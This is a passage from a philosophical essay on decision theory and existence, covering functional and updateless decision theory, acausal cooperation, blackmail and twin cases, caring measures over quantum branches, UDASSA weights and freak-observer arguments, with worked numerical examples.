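| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

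An updateless causal theorist chooses a rule but considers only its physical effects. She takes one box both times, because her rule physically affects the predictor. She still defects against her twin, because her rule has no physical effect on the twin's rule. Ordinary causation can therefore account for influence over a predictor, if we count the effects of an agent's rule, but not for influence over a copy, which has to be logical.

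It is hard to see how anyone could measure this logical influence. A researcher can learn what an act causes by assigning acts at random to similar agents, and what it is evidence for by watching them. But nobody knows how to find out by experiment what would happen if a program gave a different output everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem for functional theory. They suggest using updateless evidential theory instead, since it needs only correlations and seems to give different advice only in disputed cases like the lesion. So someone can have good reason to cooperate with a twin without believing in logical causes.

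### Cooperation across the horizon

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld applied this sort of reasoning to agents in causally separate regions. If the universe is large enough, many agents are deciding how to treat strangers they will never meet, and some of them reason much as we do. If we decide to take their values into account, that is evidence that they are taking ours into account too. Oesterheld concludes that they and we should all promote a compromise between our values, because everyone can then gain as if by trade without interacting.

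For example, suppose the departed ship has its own archivist, who learned the work from the same handbook as the archivist at home. Each has some spare money. A local project is worth 2 to whoever pays for it. Preserving works that only the other archivist treasures is worth 5 to that archivist, even if they never find out.

Let p again be the probability that the crew exist, and assume that nothing the archivist at home chooses is evidence about that. If the crew exist, let r be the probability that the ship's archivist helps given that the one at home helps, and s the probability given that the one at home does not. Helping is worth 5pr and the local project is worth 2 + 5ps, so helping is better if

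5p(r − s) > 2.

A causal theorist holds the ship's choice fixed, which means setting r equal to s, and so chooses the local project. For an evidential theorist with p at 0.9, helping is better if r exceeds s by more than about 0.44. Few strangers' decisions are likely to be that closely linked, but weaker links can be enough in a large universe. If there were certainly 10,000 other archives, and each could provide a benefit worth 0.01 to every other archive, helping would be better if r exceeded s by more than 0.02.

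The argument assumes that the distant agents exist, that correlation without causation counts as a reason to act, that people care about what happens in places they can never observe, and that they have some idea of what those agents value. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about those values. The size of r − s may be the hardest to establish, because nobody can check how distant strangers decide.

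Similar reasoning can also fail to produce mutual cooperation. A commenter on Schmied's *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) describes a person who plays a game like the twins' against a machine. The person knows that the machine has cooperated with functional agents, works out that such an agent would cooperate, and cooperates too. But the machine correctly predicts that this person would cooperate whatever the machine did, so it defects. Functional theory requires the two choices to depend on the same function, but it has no agreed test for whether two decision procedures are similar enough.

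### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, and explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he disagreed with it. In one of his examples, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting how people respond, and you are certain never to be in this position again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz calls refusing "insane", because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

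Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional decision theory makes agents better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents we compare. Among those who have already received the threat, the ones who pay do better. Agents who follow the theory may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats, but that also depends on their surroundings, since someone could set out to punish anyone who follows it.

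He also points out that agents can get many of the same benefits by having different preferences. In his version of the twin case, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a causal theorist cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, her silence reduces their total sentence from ten years to two. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way, so she loses nothing by staying silent. Likewise, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such preferences plausibly explain why evolution might have favoured this behaviour, but the explanation gives no guidance to an agent who lacks them.

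Schwarz's procreation case is about the agent's own existence. A person is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make their own life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, there is a significant probability that the person would never have been born. The person values existing very highly, even in misery, so under the theory they should have children.

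Suppose a happy life without children is worth 10, a miserable life with children 4, and never existing 0. Suppose also that the person would certainly exist if functional decision theory recommended having children, and would have a 30 per cent chance of existing if it did not. A functional theorist values having children at 4 and not having them at 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she has them. A causal theorist knows that she exists whatever she does, so she compares 4 with 10, has no children, and lives happily.

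One reader replied that the case is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, he had the same reason to think that *his* father had faced it, and so on back through the family line. The first ancestor would have had no such father, and so no reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between generations to be reliable but not perfect, and that he did not see how functional agents do better here, even statistically. The regress also seems avoidable, since each ancestor only needs to *believe* that the previous one faced the same choice.

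Everyone in a family of functional agents is miserable, while a causal theorist in the same position is happy and has no descendants. A defender could still say that more people get to exist in the functional family. But calling that family better off requires counting never being born as a loss to the people who were never born, and no theory of choice can settle by itself whether it is one.

Schwarz's other main objection is that functional theory lacks a clear account of what the agent is supposing. If the function returns "cooperate", then "it returns 'defect'" is mathematically false and so implies every statement, as in Nesov's programs. A functional theorist has to ignore most of these implications, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for which ones to keep. They also do not say whether the function's outputs for other problems stay the same. If those can change too, an agent might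 choose an act in one problem because of its advantages in another.

Schwarz suggests supposing something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". This would work well with predictors, who respond to what an agent is like. It doesn't help as much with twins, because if only one twin were a different kind of agent, the other would act as before. The agent would have to suppose that both were different, and would need a reason to do so.

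In another reply, the LessWrong user dxu argued that when you face the blackmailer, you might be the real you or only a hypothetical version, depending on whether you pay. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The disagreement resembles the one about Fallenstein's l-zombies, and in 2026 it became an open dispute about metaphysics.

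### The $100 blackmail

In Elias Schmied's blackmail example, Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing fact about you unless you pay $100. Making the threat leaves Omega slightly worse off, so it does so only if it predicts that you will pay. Suppose Omega's predictions are right 99 per cent of the time and the embarrassment would be as bad as losing $1,000.

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Expected loss beforehand | Loss after a threat |
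|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $99 | $100 |
| Refuse | 1% | $10 | $1,000 |

Nearly everyone agrees that it is wise to commit to refusing in advance. Schmied asks what an agent should do if it never had the chance, such as an AI that receives the threat as soon as it starts running. On Schmied's view, refusing then makes sense only on one of three readings:

- Other realities exist, and by refusing here the agent spares its counterparts there from blackmail.
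- There is one reality, but refusing makes the situation with the threat impossible, so that something else happens instead.
- The agent may be an abstract computation, and its output determines whether anyone makes the threat in physical reality.

Schmied sets aside predictors that simulate the agent in detail, because an agent facing one could reasonably suspect that it was in the simulation. The problem remains with much cruder predictors. Even if Omega is right only 60 per cent of the time, refusing is the better policy as long as the embarrassment costs less than $150, the break-even point at which 0.4 × 150 equals 0.6 × 100.

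People who have time to prepare can avoid the metaphysics. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, also by Schmied, proposes that they commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They can refuse a later threat out of loyalty to that commitment, even though they agree that paying would then be better for them.

Schmied tests this with a harsher case, adapted from one by Will MacAskill. You see a bomb in the left of two boxes. Opening that box would kill you painfully, while opening the other would cover your living room in glitter. Omega put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would choose the glitter if you saw a bomb, and it makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. A policy of choosing the left box almost certainly saves hours of cleaning, at a tiny risk of death. Schmied accepts that a committed person who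 sees the bomb should open the left box. Many people will take this as a reason to limit the commitment. Commitment also doesn't help the newly created AI, and Schmied does not think anyone can avoid metaphysics in the end. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* is part of the series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which ends with an argument that the metaphysics functional theory depends on is true.

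### Models, existence and impossible worlds

Several commenters replied that the AI needs only a model. One described an AI that has ordinary beliefs about what is real and calls an act good if it belongs to the strategy with the best results in its model. When this AI considers other strategies, it represents how Omega would have reasoned, and Omega certainly exists. Another commenter pointed out that causal theorists in a deterministic world also consider acts that nobody will perform, and no one accuses them of believing those possibilities are real.

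Schmied answered that causal theorists never imagine making their *own* situation impossible. This difference remains even if the AI's model contains the whole table above, because an AI that has already received the threat still needs a reason to choose by the loss expected before the threat.

The three readings don't fully provide that reason either. An AI could believe that other realities exist but care only about this one. Another might value acting on the best policy for its own sake, without any view about other realities. Schmied considers an agent that cares about alternatives without believing in them, but dismisses this as a formal trick because nobody cares about what they feel to be unreal. That may be true of most people, but it doesn't show that caring in this way would be irrational.

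One commenter compared refusing to pay with folding in poker. In the example, a player's equilibrium strategy involves rolling a die, and the roll calls for a fold when raising would win more on average. Game theorists would tell the player to fold, even in a single game against a stranger, and nobody would ask about other realities. The comparison fails because a player in equilibrium randomizes only between acts that are equally good against the opponent's strategy. The player therefore loses nothing on average by folding, whereas the blackmailed AI loses $900 by refusing.

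A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Vladimir argued that it mostly doesn't matter whether a situation "exists". If the situation is clearly defined, we can ask what happens in it and how best to act there. An agent has trouble telling whether its present situation exists, and will make systematic mistakes if it insists that the situation does. On this view, refusing to pay makes the situations without blackmail exist *more*, and "possibilities with more existence matter more".

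This removes the yes-or-no question but still relies on the notion of existence, since the amount of existence determines how much each possibility counts. Vladimir therefore needs to explain what the amounts measure. Schmied replied that most people would find this a surprising claim about reality, and that the two sides should discuss it directly instead of arguing about which agents get more utility.

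Wei Dai agreed with part of Schmied's complaint. Dai had stated the assumptions behind the 2009 post openly, including the possibility that all mathematical structures exist, and thought the later paper on functional decision theory had played down such assumptions. But Dai also raised a difficulty for the first reading. After seeing a coin land tails, an updateless agent can keep giving weight to the heads world on the grounds that it exists too, as Lewis or Tegmark would say. The agent can't say this about a world where a digit of pi is different, because it seems to make no sense for impossible worlds to exist. Dai added that the early versions of updateless decision theory do update on mathematical facts, which differs from Wyeth's reading, and that a later attempt to change this was not very satisfying.

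Schmied suggested a way to do without impossible worlds. Suppose Omega asks for money because the twentieth digit of pi is even. The agent might be a computation that has wrongly concluded that the digit is even, while in reality it is odd and Omega is rewarding people who would have paid. This seems coherent, since agents do make mistakes. But the digit is in fact even, so there is no reality in which Omega gives the reward. An agent that has checked the digit carefully should also think a mistake very unlikely, so the possibility of one gives it little reason to pay.

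### How far influence extends

If logical dependence counts as influence, causal reach is too narrow even as an account of what a choice affects. The agent's act doesn't cause the twin's, but how much the agent wins depends on whether their shared procedure returns "cooperate" or "defect". A causal theorist can reply that only causes count and that the twins are unlucky that their situation rewards a different way of choosing. But someone who accepts functional decision theory, or cooperates on evidential grounds, has to consider things that none of their acts will causally affect.

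The connection test is wider, but still too narrow. Twins who run the same code share a cause, so they pass. Two civilisations in separate spacetimes, with no causal path between them, could independently arrive at the same way of reasoning. If Oesterheld is right, each may have reason to help the other, and someone who also accepted the connection test would then be cooperating with people who did not exist by that test.

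Logical dependence cannot replace the existence predicate either. In the case of the two archivists, the archivist at home can expect a benefit of 5p(r − s) from deciding to help. Here p is the probability that anyone is aboard the ship to make a choice, and r − s measures how closely that choice would follow the one at home. If the ship's archivist would be a perfect copy, r − s is 1, but p is still 0.9. If the archivist at home learns that the ship broke up before the present crew were born, p falls to 0, and so does the expected benefit, however alike the two would have been.

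## Weights on worlds in place of yes-or-no existence

In the dispute over blackmail, Vladimir suggested that possibilities can have more or less existence, and that those with more of it matter more. A measure makes this idea precise. It gives each world w a weight μ(w) of zero or more, and an agent values an act by adding up its results across the worlds:

V(a) = Σ μ(w) · U(a, w).

If μ(w) is zero, nothing that happens at w affects the total, so w makes no difference to any decision. Every other world counts in proportion to its weight. The usual contrast between the actual world and merely possible ones is the special case where one world has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0. Doubling every weight doubles the value of every act and leaves the ranking of acts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*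 accordingly treats the rule that probabilities add up to 1 as largely a convention.

The archivist's p and 1 − p already form a measure, and the calculation is the same whether they are probabilities, degrees of reality or degrees of concern. But what would make the archivist's weights wrong depends on which of these they are.

### What a weight might measure

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four readings and finds a problem with each.

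| What is real | What a weight measures | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Belief about which world it is | Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we were very lucky, and we know nothing about what selected the real one |
| All possible worlds | Belief about which world I am in | Before observing anything, I have no reason to favour any world, yet the weights cannot all be equal |
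| Some worlds more than others | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All possible worlds | How much I care about the world | This seems arbitrary too, though perhaps values are allowed to be |

The weights cannot all be equal if there are infinitely many worlds. With one world for each whole number, equal positive weights add up to infinity, and weights of zero add up to zero.

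A commenter proposed integrating over the worlds. If worlds differ only in some physical constant x between 0 and 1, we can spread the weight evenly over that interval. Each single world then has zero weight, but a range of values has positive weight, so the rule about dropping worlds has to apply to ranges instead. But "evenly" depends on how we describe the worlds. Spreading the weight evenly over x gives half of it to worlds where x is below 0.5, while spreading it evenly over x² gives those worlds only a quarter.

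Dai's general complaint is that the weights should represent total ignorance, but any particular set contains information, which must have come from somewhere. Evolution may have built useful expectations into our genes, but the same question arises about where evolution started. Dai therefore leans towards reading the weights as degrees of care, since people may be entitled to arbitrary values but not to arbitrary beliefs. Dai concedes that this might only add another hard problem about values to those we already have.

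One reader asked why, on this interpretation, people shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well for them. Dai answered that hardly anyone has such preferences. Someone who became convinced that all worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets. That is true of most people, but it gives no reason to criticise someone who did buy the tickets. Such a person is probably mistaken if the weights are beliefs about which world is real, but only unusual if they are degrees of care.

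Another reader imagined an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads as much as the worlds where it landed tails. The altruist is nearly certain of being in a tails world, so care and belief must be different numbers. One answer was that a world's weight in a decision combines how much the agent cares about it with how much the agent can influence it. After the toss, the altruist usually can't do anything for the heads worlds. In counterfactual mugging they can, and an updateless agent pays. But this answer doesn't explain the altruist's near-certainty about tails, which is a belief about their own location and isn't included in a measure of care.

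### Caring about every branch

Quantum mechanics may provide weights that nobody has to choose. On the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and each branch has a number called its squared amplitude. Physicists ordinarily use this number as the probability of the result, following the Born rule. But if every result is certain to occur, it is hard to say what the number is a probability of.

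Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that the person making the measurement has nothing to be uncertain about. She knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another "down", and that both will be continuations of her. She can still use decision theory, because she cares about all her successors and has to weigh their interests against one another. The numbers that look like probabilities are then a "caring measure" of how much she cares about each branch.

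In Greaves's example, someone must decide whether to sign a form before a measurement. If she signs, the successor who sees "up" will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and the one who sees "down" will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor eats anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If she cares about the "down" branch to degree 0.7 and the "up" branch to degree 0.3, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should sign.

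David Deutsch and David Wallace proved that a rational agent must weight branches by their squared amplitudes, assuming that it doesn't matter how a measurement is carried out. This assumption rules out caring equally about every branch, which might seem fairer because all the successors are equally real. Suppose the squared amplitudes are 1/3 for "up" and 2/3 for "down". One apparatus might produce a single branch for each result, and another might produce one "up" branch and two "down" branches of equal amplitude. Someone who cares equally about each branch gives "down" a weight of 1/2 with the first apparatus and 2/3 with the second. Greaves thinks that a person could reasonably care how many successors she has.

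Her own objection is that there is no definite number of branches to count. Branches separate gradually, and a slightly different way of dividing reality into branches can change their number enormously while hardly changing their total squared amplitude. She concludes that an Everettian may accept the Born rule as a basic principle of rationality, much as people accept without proof that they should care about their own future selves. Someone can reject the principle without contradicting themselves, but they will have trouble finding another well-defined rule.

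*Ethics in Many Worlds* shows why the weights matter with a choice between five hours at a spa today and two hours in ten days. If the world split in two every day and every copy counted fully, the later visit would give 1,024 copies two hours each, or 2,048 hours in all. If the total weight instead stayed constant as branches divided, the later visit would be worth only two hours, less than the five hours today. The post questions whether weight should matter morally, since an experience in a low-weight branch feels the same as any other, and quotes the physicist Lev Vaidman's remark that "I do not directly experience the measure of my existence".

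A commenter answered that the measure generalises *counting* experiences and is not a feature of the experiences themselves. One person's headache feels no worse if a thousand other people have headaches too, but a thousand and one headaches are worse than one. This seems a good reply to Vaidman's point, though it doesn't show that squared amplitude is the right way to count.

Anyone who uses a caring measure also has to explain why we should believe quantum mechanics. If every sequence of results occurs in some branch, any sequence we observe fits the theory. Greaves suggests that people should treat results in high-weight branches as they would treat results that a theory made probable, because the caring measure fixes the bets they would accept beforehand. She admits that this betting argument doesn't answer someone who regards all such results as irrelevant to the theory. In *On the Everettian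 epistemic problem*, Greaves (2007) maintains that solving the practical problem of how to act does solve the problem of what to believe.

### Exchanging probability for utility

Agents' choices cannot show which reading of the weights is correct, because the readings can use the same numbers in the same formula. Choices do not even determine the numbers, since two agents who can each improve either of two worlds, but not both, might make the same choice with different weights.

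| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: weight × utility of improving it | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Second agent: weight × utility of improving it | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 |

Both agents improve world A. The first thinks A is far more probable, or more real, than B, while the second gives the worlds equal weight but values what happens in A more. They will also make the same choice in every other case if the second agent's utilities are always 1.6 times the first agent's in A and 0.4 times in B.

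The general result takes one line to prove. Let μ and ν be any two measures that are positive at the same worlds, and define a new utility function by

U′(a, w) = [μ(w) ÷ ν(w)] · U(a, w).

Then ν(w) · U′(a, w) = μ(w) · U(a, w) at every world, so every act has the same value under both descriptions.

An agent who gives a world zero weight chooses exactly like one who gives it positive weight but is indifferent to everything that could happen there. So even though no finite utility can make up for a weight of zero, choices can't distinguish someone who is certain that a world isn't real from someone who doesn't care what happens in it.

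This need not conflict with Savage's theorem that a rational agent's preferences determine a unique probability for each event. As Greaves explains, Savage's method attaches value to consequences, such as winning $10, and assumes that a consequence has the same value whichever state obtains. On that assumption, someone who would rather win $10 on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. This is a sensible way to find out what people think about a coin. But to apply it to whole worlds, we would have to assume that $10 matters equally in each of them, when we wanted to find out whether someone cares equally about different worlds.

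The result depends on adding up values world by world. Some people would rather lose half of all branches for certain than take an even chance of losing them all. If only one branch is real and each half has a probability of one half, both options carry the same risk of losing it. A preference between them therefore suggests that the agent cares about the whole collection of branches, perhaps wanting something to survive somewhere. The preference reflects the agent's values and beliefs, so the agent could have it even if the collection doesn't exist.

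### Weights from short programs

Physics provides squared amplitudes only within a single branching history. In 2013, *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* argued from this that a degree of reality can't be what matters morally, because it is always a ratio. The same future world might make up 5 per cent of what follows from one world and 25 per cent of what follows from another. One reader pointed out that mass is also a ratio, to a standard such as the kilogram. The author replied that separate histories have no common standard. Ratios are enough for choosing between acts, but someone who cares about unconnected universes still needs a scale that covers them all.

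One proposal is UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed it on an internet mailing list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains both parts of the name.

The universal distribution gives each pattern of information a weight equal to the probability that a general-purpose computer will print it when running a program of random bits. If the shortest program that prints the pattern is K bits long, the weight is roughly 1/2^K, so a pattern whose shortest program is ten bits shorter has about 1,024 times the weight.

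The self-selection assumption connects these weights to experience. An observer-moment is a stretch of someone's conscious life too brief to contain any noticeable change. Finney says you should think of your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with higher-weight ones more likely to be drawn.

Finney expects most of the weight of observers like us to come from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and another that finds the observer in it. If, for illustration, the first part needs 1,000 bits and the second 400, the observer-moment has a weight of about 1/2^1,400. A program that described the same moment directly, neuron by neuron, might need trillions of bits, so it would add almost nothing by comparison. The theory therefore gives more weight to observers who evolved in a universe with simple laws. Exact copies also add weight, whereas under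 Kosoy and Appel's test the number of copies has no meaning.

The weights depend on which computer, or which programming language, is used. If a translator of c bits lets one computer run another's programs, the shortest program for a pattern can grow by at most c bits, and the pattern's weight can shrink by a factor of at most about 2^c. Finney regards this limit as a reason to call the distribution natural, but for a translator of only 100 bits the factor is about 10^30. Someone could also design a computer on which the single digit 1 is a complete program for their favourite world, which would then have at least half of all the weight. Observations can eventually outweigh a fixed factor between worlds that predict different observations, but the factor never goes away between worlds that predict the same ones, such as two that differ only in what happens in some isolated universe.

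Continuous families of worlds cause a further difficulty. Every program is a finite string of bits, so we can list all programs, but we can't list all the numbers between 0 and 1. If the physical constant x can take any of those values, most of them have digits that no program can generate, so worlds with those exact values get zero weight. A defender can dismiss such worlds as unreal, but that ignores Yudkowsky's warning against giving zero probability to a kind of universe that might be ours. The alternative is to weight ranges of x, which brings back the choice between spreading the weight over x and over x².

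Even after the computer is chosen, one must still decide what counts as an observer. Finney notes that a rule favouring high-weight patterns seems to suggest that you might be a table, or the number 3, and in practice restricts the rule to patterns similar to ourselves. Dai later gave up the approach, and *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* dates that change to before updateless decision theory.

### Observers formed by chance

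Elias Schmied's series on metaphysics, which includes *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, closes with an argument that everyone already gives some weight to almost every large universe. It relies on "freak observers", which arise by coincidence and have experiences like ours that are not caused by a world like ours. The best-known example is a Boltzmann brain, which forms out of randomly moving particles, complete with false memories, and then falls apart. Schmied also imagines a storm that happens, for a moment, to carry out the right computation. The argument runs as follows:

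1. Our experiences are compatible with many possible universes, including some where we are freak observers.
2. In almost any universe with enough moving parts, we cannot rule out being one, so the probability is above zero.
3. If our choices can make a difference in such universes, we should take them into account.
4. We therefore always act as if these universes are real, at least to a small extent.
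5. So in practice we believe that they exist.

Schmied calls this collection of universes "Tegmark 3.5" because it lies between the quantum multiverse and Tegmark's Level IV. It leaves out very small universes and large ones that are extremely simple, and it doesn't determine how much weight any of the others should have.

Some readers questioned the second step. If an experience takes time, a coincidence lasting a moment may be too short to contain one. Schmied answered that some coincidences last longer, and a critic replied that these would be much rarer. Being rarer doesn't reduce their probability to zero, but continuous families of worlds might. A world can be possible and still have zero weight, just as each exact value of x has zero weight when we spread weight evenly over an interval. Schmied acknowledges this exception but knows of no serious theory that uses it.

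The third step relies on evidential or logical influence. A Boltzmann brain that is about to fall apart can't cause much, so it can make a difference only if other things depend on the same decision. A causal theorist will reject this step. One of Schmied's critics did too, and also denied that trade without causal contact involves any real action.

For people who accept logical influence, the main problem becomes the size of the weights. One commenter objected that a probability can be above zero and still be far too small to affect any choice anyone will ever face. The commenter described a number whose decimal digits record what every possible program does, and so describe everyone who could be computed, but was not at all concerned about those people. Schmied replied that the argument leaves this question about weights open, but the fourth step needs an answer to it. If freak-observer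 universes together have a weight of 1/2^100, they can outweigh a benefit of 1 in the familiar world only when more than 10^30 is at stake in them. An agent who takes them into account will therefore nearly always make the same choices as one who has never heard of them.

Schmied appeals to these universes partly to justify refusing to pay the blackmailer. Someone who has received the threat might be a freak observer in a universe where Omega foresaw a refusal and so never made the threat. Refusing then helps a counterpart in that universe who has a real future. As Schmied says, this argument requires the agent to care about the counterpart, and an agent who gives such universes very little weight should still pay.

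The last step does not follow even if the weights are large. The archivist takes account of both the crew's survival and the loss of the ship, and may give each a probability of one half, without believing that both happened. Similarly, an agent can give some weight to each of a thousand universes while believing that exactly one of them is real. One of Schmied's critics observed that "exist" can refer to something objective that doesn't depend on our values, even if we can never find out what it applies to. Schmied calls the new notion of existence softer and more permissive. It even covers logically impossible universes that we are not clever enough to rule out, which suggests that it describes the limits of our knowledge rather than what exists.

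### Does the argument undermine itself?

The physicist Sean Carroll has objected to a related line of thought about Boltzmann brains. If our best physics implies that nearly all observers with our experiences are Boltzmann brains, we should conclude that we probably are too. But then our memories of textbooks and experiments are false, and we have no reason to believe the physics that led to the conclusion. Carroll calls such reasoning cognitively unstable and rejects cosmological theories that lead to it.

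Schmied thinks the instability shows that we should never have been certain of our picture of the world, and that the new argument is safe because it doesn't start from physics. This is partly right. The argument needs only a small chance that our experiences are misleading, and someone who puts that chance at one in a million can still trust the evidence almost completely. But the argument becomes less safe as the weight on these universes increases. A freak observer that lasts for a moment has no time to work through the argument's five steps, and could at most have the false impression of having done so. Anyone who thinks they are *probably* a freak observer therefore has little reason to trust the argument, so it can't support giving these universes most of the weight.

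### Giving existence less significance

Paul Christiano has suggested that we instead "move away from ascribing metaphysical significance to existing". He also thinks it likely that what the physical world looks like is partly a matter of preference. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because the ship can't have both survived and broken up just because one archivist wants the crew to be alive and another doesn't care. A critic in the discussion of Schmied's argument offered a milder version, in which people who don't care about a universe may treat it as non-existent when they make decisions. This version doesn't require changing what "exists" means, and the exchange of probability for utility supports it, because zero weight and complete indifference lead to the same choices.

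*Pluralistic Existence in Many Many-Worlds* considers the stronger idea that calling a place real just means "I should care about what takes place there". The post suggests that this meaning is what remains once we stop requiring real places to be causally connected to us, a requirement that would exclude most kinds of multiverse. Like Dai's 2012 suggestion, this idea has trouble accounting for the archivist, who needs to know whether there is a crew before deciding whether to keep caring about them.

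### Weights on worlds and weights on things

People who believe that every possible world exists have a special need for a measure that assigns weights to worlds. If someone drops a ball, it falls in some worlds and rises in others, and a list of existing worlds gives no reason to expect either. Weights give a reason to expect the ball to fall if the worlds where it falls have nearly all of the weight. But weights alone can't guide a choice. If every act led to the same results with the same weights, no act would be better than any other. The agent also needs to know how the results depend on the act, which is what causal, evidential and functional decision theorists disagree about.

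We might try to extend a measure on worlds to the things in them. It is natural to define how much a thing x exists as the total weight of the worlds where E!x is true. The crew of the departed ship then exist to degree p. This definition already uses the existence predicate, and a small example shows that we still need the predicate once we have the degrees.

Suppose two ships left home, each with a crew who would speak the lost language, and each crew exists to degree 0.5. In one case, both ships survived at the same worlds. The language is then alive at worlds carrying half the total weight, so funding the school is worth 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6, and the archivist should instead restore the recordings, which is worth 8. In another case, exactly one ship survived at every world. The language is then certain to be alive, so funding the school is worth 10, and the archivist should fund it. Each crew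 exists to the same degree in both cases, so to choose correctly the archivist also has to know which crew exists at which world.
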